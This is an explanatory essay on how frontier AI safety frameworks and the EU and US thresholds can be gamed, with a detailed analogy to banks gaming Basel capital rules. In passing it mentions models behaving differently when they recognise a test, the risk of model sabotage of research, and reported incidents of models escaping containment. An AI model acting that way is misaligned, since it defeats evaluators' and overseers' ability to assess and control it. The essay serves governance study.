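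METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 developers' frameworks. All 12 include a procedure for updating the policy, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven include a promise to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests.

### How the three frameworks differ

The frameworks differ in when they require safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only before external release, though it also has security requirements for model weights.

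| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
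| Levels | One threshold for each risk | High and Critical | Critical levels, and lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Effect of competitors | A promise to delay applies only in certain competitive situations | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards | The company may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are |

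OpenAI tracks a capability only if the threat is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that these criteria cover only dangers that someone has already named and can measure. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and deals with it through other policies, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, so the same ability could count as dangerous there and fall outside OpenAI's framework.

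All three companies take competitors into account. This makes sense for each company individually, because holding back a model prevents little extra harm if an equally dangerous one is already available without safeguards. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. As a partial check, Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, to approve any risk report that relies heavily on this argument.

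These voluntary frameworks are separate from the companies' legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal compliance and, unlike the Preparedness Framework, depends on compute thresholds set by law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, so neither company can avoid its legal duties by rewriting its voluntary thresholds.

### When every model passes the test

Many tests for dangerous abilities are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that can't answer questions about growing a virus probably can't help someone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them all may still be little help in a laboratory.

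Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and uses a test that every dangerous model would pass but only 10% of harmless ones would. If the model fails, the evaluator can rule out danger. If it passes, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 71%. Now suppose models improve until 95% of harmless ones pass too. A pass then raises the probability only to 21%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from it. This is called saturation, and it can happen without anyone gaming the test.

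Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The results do not show that the risk is high either, and the company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but those results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

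The problem is similar for AI research. From March 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to the system card, the model had saturated most of the automated tests, and the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

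People who use a model every day may be the best judges of whether it could do a colleague's job. But there were only 16 of them, and all worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model. They could also disagree about what an entry-level researcher does. Their answer mattered less because Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, similar to the analysis it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold.

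Even a numerical result can depend on judgment. In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs, and METR did not consider these figures robust. If a framework required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, the model would need them under the second and third figures but not the first. A developer could avoid the requirement by choosing the lowest figure, without changing the model or falsifying any runs.

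None of the three frameworks uses a time horizon as a threshold, but Anthropic's first policy specified autonomy tests based on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model can recognise that it is being tested, the results are harder to interpret, because it may behave differently when it is not being tested.

### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

Anthropic's earlier policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The third level, ASL-3, included protection against the theft of model weights. The only insiders it did not originally have to guard against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as employees working for a capable foreign government. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

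Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main biological threat came from many people gaining access to a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, the company was more concerned about sabotage by the model.

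These reasons are coherent, but Anthropic could probably have given most of them when it wrote the standard in October 2024. Instead, it narrowed the standard just before it had to comply. It may have found that it couldn't meet the old wording, or it may not have examined the wording closely until then. The timing is a reason to suspect gaming, but it doesn't prove it. Google DeepMind later moved in the other direction. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, its April 2026 update expanded its security standard for misuse risks to include protection against insider threats.

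### A moving threshold for AI research

Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research more often.

| Date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, which Anthropic clarified as progress in AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity |
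| July 2026 | Not reached if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |

Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold on 24 February 2026, two weeks after saying that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached it. The current threshold is much higher. A model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

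The second condition requires twice the normal rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, if better methods and more compute normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. The company compares progress with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. In November, METR's estimate of 1.9 times was just below the required doubling.

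The July revision also made the threshold harder to reach by excluding AI gains that only offset a slowdown. Suppose capabilities normally improve by 12 points a year, but a chip shortage would cut this to 4. If AI tools bring the rate back to 12, they have tripled it, but the model has not crossed the threshold because the rate is no higher than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and in this case progress might continue at the same speed instead of accelerating. The rule fits that purpose, but it means a company can depend heavily on AI to do its research and still be below its own threshold.

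The definition also affects when Anthropic must have a risk report reviewed externally. Anthropic requires this review only if a model crosses the threshold and the public version of the report omits important information, although the Trust can request a review at any time.

### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that commitment with narrower ones. Anthropic will delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and its own safeguards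 fall short of theirs. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic gives three main reasons: ambiguous tests had made it hard to persuade others that a danger was real, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cites the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which says security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

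Anthropic also considered making ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but rejected this because it would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Outsiders would have found such a change harder to notice than an openly withdrawn promise, because Anthropic could have kept reporting that it met every level.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the update broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the update, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. It concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. Both accounts can be true, since people may reasonably rely on a promise without studying its exceptions.

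In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

Without the old promise, Anthropic can still slow down. Later in 2026, it delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Outsiders can't use the policy to predict a pause because the company decides whether one is necessary.

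### Cases where developers chose the higher rating

Developers do not always interpret doubtful results in their own favour. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, and it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity in February 2026. Anthropic also applied ASL-3 safeguards while it was still unsure whether they were necessary.

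Developers could be cautious in these cases without taking on an excessive burden. Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but doubts it could do the same for the higher levels. A high cyber rating can also serve as advertising. The Critical level is a stronger test of whether a company will rate its own model strictly, because it applies during development as well as at launch.

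On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before from internal tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

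OpenAI accepted real drawbacks by pausing some training and limiting access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the access limits would also prevent some legitimate security work. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which criticises self-assessment by developers, acknowledges that OpenAI disclosed facts against its own interest. But it objects that OpenAI both defined Critical and applied the definition, so nobody outside the company can say how the rating compares with another developer's.

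OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the model's Critical rating and 27 days after its first warning. The framework allowed this once OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level. The company therefore had to work out what was sufficient while it was preparing the launch. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching its thresholds.

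OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the model had needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI had introduced a safety review at each stage of development, but said only that its internal safety group "may" review the decisions.

### A threshold for the whole industry

OpenAI has also proposed capability limits that all developers would share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base them on perplexity and other evaluations. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model exceeded a limit. OpenAI does not specify who would enforce this.

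Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. One way to calculate it is

perplexity = 2^(B / T)

where B is the total information, in bits, that the model lacks about the text, and T is the number of tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with B = 3,000. If one developer's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model has a perplexity of 8. If the other's splits it into 1,250, its model has a perplexity of about 5.3. With a limit at 6, only the second model would need extra safeguards.

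Developers could correct for this difference by measuring information per character, but they would also have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' results to help develop a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

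## How banks adapted to risk-based capital rules

Many large banks use risk models they build themselves to set part of their own capital requirements. Researchers can compare these models' predictions with what borrowers later did, but nobody can yet make a similar comparison for AI safety frameworks. Regulators introduced the internal-model approach after banks had learned to work around a simpler rule.

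A bank's capital is mainly money that shareholders have invested, plus profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses. A bank with $100 million of loans, funded by $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital, can lose $8 million before its depositors are at risk. Banks tend to hold less capital than would be best for everyone else, because governments usually protect depositors if a bank fails.

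In 1988, central banks and supervisors from twelve countries agreed on a common minimum, known as the Basel Accord. The Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) gives the rule:

capital ≥ 8% × sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

The rules used only five weights. Cash and loans to the governments of rich countries had a weight of 0%, most loans to banks 20%, home mortgages 50%, and loans to private companies 100%. Loans to some public bodies could have a weight of 10%. The Committee acknowledged that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements".

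### The same $8 million for safe and weak borrowers

A bank with $100 million of company loans needed $8 million of capital, whether the borrowers were safe or close to bankruptcy. Suppose safe loans earn 0.8% a year after expected losses and weak ones 2%. In a severe recession, the bank would lose 1% on safe loans and 9% on weak ones, after counting interest.

| $ million | Half safe, half weak | All weak |
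|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 100 |
| Required capital | 8 | 8 |
| Profit in an ordinary year | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Return on capital | 17.5% | 25% |
| Loss in a severe recession | 5 | 9 |

The bank can raise its return by selling the safe loans and making more weak ones. Its capital ratio stays at 8%, but a severe recession would now wipe out its capital.

### Less capital for the same risk

In 2000, David Jones, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, described several ways banks reduced their required capital without reducing their risk by a similar amount. One was to sell their best loans. Others relied on securitisation, in which a separate company holds a pool of loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. Investors paid more if the bank promised to cover the first losses, so banks often made that promise and kept most of the risk.

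Suppose a bank covered the first $3 million of losses on a $100 million pool of loans, and the pool lost less than that in most years. Under US rules in the 1990s, the amount of capital the bank needed depended on how it arranged the deal.

| Arrangement | Required capital, $ million |
|---|---|
| The bank keeps the loans | 8 |
| The bank sells the loans and covers the first $3 million of losses | 3 |
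| The separate company makes the loans itself, and the bank covers the first $3 million | 0.24 |

In the second case, regulators capped the capital requirement at the most the bank could lose. In the third, the bank had never owned the loans, so regulators treated its promise as an ordinary $3 million guarantee and required 8% capital against it. American regulators closed this gap in 2001.

Credit lines gave banks an even simpler way to reduce the capital they needed. If a bank offered a company a $100 million credit line for more than a year, half the unused amount counted, so an unused line required $4 million of capital. A line that lasted a year or less required none. Banks responded to this notch by offering 364-day credit lines that they could renew each year. Basel II, the next version of the rules, counted 20% of short credit lines, and Basel III counts 40% of most lines, whatever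 their length.

Williams (2026) reports in *Banks have 'commitment' issues with the new Basel proposal* that American regulators may delete part of the long-standing definition of a credit line, leaving banks unsure how to classify large parts of their lending.

The one-year limit also applied to loans between banks. A loan to a bank outside the rich countries had a weight of 20% if it was due within a year and 100% if it was due later. The Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation* argues that this encouraged the short-term lending that contributed to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. The rule did give banks a reason to make short loans, but lenders also prefer short loans when borrowers are risky because they can withdraw sooner, so it is uncertain how much the rule contributed.

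Under the Accord, the average capital ratio at major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The ratio alone does not show whether banks raised new capital or reduced lending, or whether they offset the improvement by choosing riskier assets with the same risk weight. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues asked both questions when they reviewed the evidence for the Committee.

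### When banks estimated the risk themselves

Basel II, agreed in 2004, was meant to remove the incentive to hold weak loans by making required capital depend on each borrower's risk. Large banks could estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year and put it into a formula that set the risk weight. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

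In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested these estimates on German company loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted internal models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years these banks reported default estimates for two groups of loans, but the estimates affected required capital for only one group.

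| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |

Banks rated the first group as safer, but its borrowers defaulted more often. The banks also charged this group higher interest, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier.

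The two groups contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. The banks were predicting the same event, but one bank's estimate might affect its required capital while another's did not. Estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower, which reduced required capital for a typical borrower by 12.5–17.5%.

Banks underestimated default rates most for low-risk borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate reduced required capital the most. Banks with less spare capital gave the same company lower default estimates than better-capitalised banks did. Underestimation was worse under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

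Banks underestimated risk more for new loans than for existing loans that moved to the new system. By 2010, the underestimate was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and say that their findings are not about outright fraud. They raise the possibility that banks had less reason to record unfavourable information about a borrower if it was hard for a supervisor to check.

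The pattern is strong evidence that banks as a group responded to the incentive, though it does not show that any particular bank did so deliberately. The recession of 2008–09 alone does not explain it. Models based on good years would underestimate defaults in a bad one, but that should have affected both groups, and the gap between them lasted into the recovery. The order of approval does not explain it well either, because banks generally started with the portfolios they had the best data on.

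If capital requirements had been based on actual default rates, banks that used internal models would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the loans under those models. These banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the fixed risk weights.

### Three repairs and what they cost

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators kept internal models but added limits that depended less on them.

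The first is the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's highest-quality capital by its total exposures without using risk weights. Basel III sets a minimum of 3%. Classifying a loan as safe doesn't help a bank meet this minimum, but the bank needs as much capital for $100 million of government bonds as for $100 million of weak company loans. If the leverage ratio is the binding limit, the bank has a reason to swap the bonds for the loans. The Basle Committee foresaw this in 1988, when it preferred risk weights partly because they don't discourage banks from holding low-risk assets. American regulators relaxed their stricter version of the ratio in 2025 for much the same reason.

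The output floor limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $100 million under the standard weights and $49 million under its own models. With a capital requirement of 8%, the floor raises the capital it needs from $3.9 million to $5.8 million.

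The floor also raises the requirement for a bank whose loans really are that safe, which restores some of the old incentive to choose riskier borrowers. Banks can still underestimate risk to some extent without falling below the floor. A bank whose models would give $90 million if they were accurate could report $76 million, a reduction as large as the typical German one.

In a stress test, a supervisor estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve uses its own models, so a bank cannot lower the estimated loss by adjusting its internal estimates. But the estimated loss can change sharply from year to year, which makes it hard for banks to plan.

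*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 in September to average each bank's stress test results over two years and seek public comment on the test each year. The averaging starts in 2028. The Federal Reserve expects its changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing total requirements, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, said they would significantly weaken the test. Averaging makes the results steadier, but slower to respond when a bank becomes riskier.

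### Looking safer on the reporting date

Even an accurate ratio can mislead if it is measured on only one day. A bank can shrink its balance sheet just before the reporting date and expand it again afterwards, which is known as window dressing.

Banks often do this with repos, short-term loans in which the borrower sells securities and agrees to buy them back. In a 2015 working paper for the US Office of Financial Research, the economist Benjamin Munyan found that dealers owned by non-American banks withdrew about $170 billion from one part of the American repo market at the end of each quarter. Many of these banks calculated their leverage on the quarter's last day. American banks had to report averages, which gave them less reason to withdraw.

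The investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed in September 2008, is a documented case of deliberate window dressing. A court-appointed examiner reported in 2010 that Lehman had removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of its second quarter of 2008 by booking repos as sales. Internal emails showed that the purpose was to report lower leverage.

Daily averages make window dressing much harder but require more record-keeping. The Basel Committee decided in 2019 that banks should disclose daily averages for repos. Training compute is a running total, so it isn't vulnerable to window dressing, but an AI company's revenue run rate is. A developer that measures only four weeks of sales could time a promotion or a large customer's work to fall within them.

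### Basel III is still unfinished

The European Union has applied most of the final Basel III rules since January 2025. The output floor began at 50% and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. In 2025, the EU postponed the rules for trading risk until 2027. The United Kingdom has set most of its version to start in January 2027.

Schroeder reports in *Pourquoi les banques de Wall Street souhaitent que les démocrates soutiennent leur* that a 2023 US plan would have raised large banks' capital by about 20%, while the Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal would cut it by about 4.8%. Banks lobbied against the 2023 plan and want both parties to support the 2026 proposal so that it is harder for a later government to reverse.

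On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed expected to finish the rules soon but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. A lawsuit accuses her of secretly meeting bank executives to manipulate the proposal. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reports that the Fed asked the court to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending. Banks can therefore try to change the measure itself as well as their reported figures.

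### How far the comparison with AI goes

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is coarser than the 1988 weights because it sorts models into only two groups. A developer can make a model more capable without crossing the threshold, just as a bank could hold riskier loans at the same weight. But the capital rules made riskier loans more attractive to banks, while AI developers want more capable models whether or not a threshold exists.

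Both systems also allow activity to move outside what they measure. A bank could have a separate company hold loans while keeping much of the risk itself. Similarly, distillation leaves the larger model's training compute out of the smaller model's total. But distillation also makes models cheaper to run, so using it is weak evidence that a developer is trying to avoid the measure.

Banks and AI developers both assess their own risk, but banks' estimates can soon be checked against actual defaults. If a bank estimates that 1.8% of its 50,000 loans will default in a year, it expects 900 defaults. If 1,250 loans default, or 2.5%, researchers can see that the estimate was too low. Suppose developers estimate that each of 50 AI models has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which works out to one catastrophe every 20 years on average. If the true risk were twice as high, there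 would be one every 10 years on average, and a regulator would learn very little from a decade without any.

Bank supervisors also have more information to work with. Banks follow common accounting standards, and German banks report their large loans to a central register that shows how different lenders assess the same borrower. American banks generally have a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months, according to STL.News' *Fed Eases Examination Rules for Community Banks* (2026), and the largest have examiners who work with them all year. Governments can weaken this supervision too. The National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November, that limits which problems two American bank regulators can formally require banks to fix.

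German banks underestimated risk even though supervisors had approved their models and could check them against later defaults. AI developers face fewer such checks, but they don't necessarily understate risk more, because the extent of understatement also depends on how much a low estimate saves. Behn and colleagues could measure that saving for bank capital, but nobody has measured it for AI safeguards.

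AI regulators could use a crude measure to back up a sophisticated one, as bank regulators do with the leverage ratio. For example, they could require outside scrutiny of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, even if the developer's own tests indicate little danger. Unlike the leverage ratio, this threshold would need regular revision as training methods improve.

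## Numerical triggers and judgment-based standards

A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a bright-line rule, because anyone can check a car's speed against a stated number. A law against driving too fast for the conditions is a standard, because someone has to judge each case. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a rule, while a duty to take special care with dangerous models would be a standard.

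The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the two by cost. A rule usually costs more to write, Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards*, because legislators must work out the answer in advance. A standard costs more to use, because people have to guess how it applies to them and a court or official has to decide afterwards. Legislators pay for the writing once, while the cost of use recurs with every case:

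total cost = cost of writing + number of cases × cost per case

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs €20 million to write and €1 million per case, while a standard costs €5 million to write and €4 million per case. The rule costs €15 million more to write but saves €3 million per case, so it breaks even at five cases and is cheaper after that.

It is unclear which side of the break-even point AI is on. The drafters of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the AI Act. The same site cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Technical change also shortens a rule's life. If legislators have to rewrite a rule every two years, each version takes new work to write and has to break even on only two years of cases.

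Kaplow also found that people are more likely to behave as the law intends if they can easily find out in advance what it requires. That favours rules, as long as they are easy to read. But Kaplow treats a law's complexity separately from its timing, and a rule can be very complicated. For example, 10^25 is a simple number, but the Commission's annex on what to count towards it is complicated.

### What gaming changes

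With a numerical trigger, developers know exactly where to stop. Nvidia could design the H20 chip to score 1.3% below an export limit because the US government had published the limit. A judgment-based standard has no such target, but a developer can try to persuade the official who decides. Developers with many lawyers will do this better than small ones, and two officials may judge similar models differently.

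Kaplow's comparison can include both kinds of gaming as extra costs per case. The table keeps the invented costs of writing the rule and the standard. It adds €2 million per case for models that developers trim to fit the rule, and €1 million per case for arguments over the standard.

| Situation | Rule, € million per case | Standard, € million per case | Break-even number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
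| No gaming | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Developers trim models to fit the rule | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| They also argue over the standard | 3 | 5 | 7.5 |

With ten cases, the rule costs less than the standard in the first and third rows and more in the second. If trimming cost more than €3 million per case and nobody argued over the standard, the rule would never be cheaper.

A standard based on danger may also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties or disclose them. Regulators get most of their information about new models from developers, so they would have worse evidence for applying the standard. A compute threshold doesn't discourage testing in this way, because test results don't affect whether a model crosses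 it.

### The European mixture

The AI Act sets a numerical threshold but allows exceptions in both directions based on judgment. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

The rebuttal is meant to be rare. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of the Act's text, the developer must show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer submits its arguments with the notification, which is due within two weeks. The Commission must reject them if they are not substantial enough.

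The Commission has to justify a designation. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The annex also includes a numerical threshold. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

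These procedures decide who has to act when the evidence is unclear, which matters because tests for dangerous abilities often give ambiguous results. Let D be the cost of the extra duties, q the chance that the Commission accepts a rebuttal from a model just above the threshold, and p the chance that it designates the same model just below. Above the threshold, the developer expects to pay D × (1 − q). Below it, the developer expects to pay D × p. The difference is

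gain from staying below = D × (1 − q − p)

If the duties cost €5 million, q is 30% and p is 20%, staying below the threshold saves €2.5 million on average. If the Commission never used either power, staying below would save the full €5 million. If the Commission judged models only by their capabilities, it would treat the same model alike on both sides of the threshold, so p would equal 1 − q and the average saving would be zero. The discretionary powers therefore reduce the incentive to trim a model, but only to the extent that developers expect the Commission to use them.

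The legal test also depends on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is slightly different from how dangerous the model is. As the frontier advances, a model whose capabilities stay the same becomes harder to designate, and the presumption that it meets the test becomes easier to rebut, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

Finally, the European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission says it must do this when technological developments make it necessary. If developers expect the threshold to move, they gain less by planning a model around it, but their legal duties also become harder to plan for.

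### What the Commission has done so far

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public record of an accepted rebuttal, a designation below the threshold or a change to the threshold. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a designation should eventually appear there. An accepted rebuttal could easily go unnoticed, because the only sign of it would be a large model missing from the list.

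The Commission has not made designation a priority. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal document in which the Commission postponed work on the criteria for designating models. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July, delayed many other duties but kept the original timetable for those on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The official text shows no change to Article 52.

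The scientific panel is also new. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June for two-year terms, and The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists model classification among their subjects. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in late November the members were still deciding what their first work should cover. They had already contributed to questions that the Commission's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped containment. The incidents prompted that inquiry, and the AI Office didn't need a compute figure to start it.

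The lack of cases so far is weak evidence that the Commission will leave these powers unused, because it could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But a developer planning a model today has no successful rebuttal or past designation to guide its decisions.

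### American state laws

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The California and New York laws rely mainly on numbers.

SB 53 sets one threshold for a model's training compute and another for its developer's revenue. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework too.

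A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, which are companies that control the developer or are under the same control. A large group therefore cannot avoid the condition by putting its AI research into a subsidiary that sells nothing. An investor without control is not an affiliate, however much money it provides. A start-up could therefore raise $5 billion from such investors, train a model well above 10^26 operations and still avoid the fuller duties because it has no revenue.

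Revenue also lags behind capability. If SB 53 had applied throughout 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million would have kept it outside the large category all year, even though it was selling some of the world's most capable models. A developer could also fall above or below the $500 million threshold depending on whether it books its partners' sales gross or net.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with conditions based on the cost of compute. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of compute, which would have closed a gap in the European counting rules. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, including the $500 million revenue condition. The two laws still impose different duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York requires incident reports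 within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on severity.

The state and European rules differ most in how they can change. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this with the European Commission's power to amend its thresholds and warns that legal definitions of frontier models may drift apart. It wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on capabilities and keep it current.

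An American agency with that power would face more resistance from the courts than the Commission does. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two reasons. Courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice known as Chevron deference, until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress would therefore have to spell out the power to update a definition, which would reduce some of the flexibility.

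### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies instead of deciding which models to cover. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

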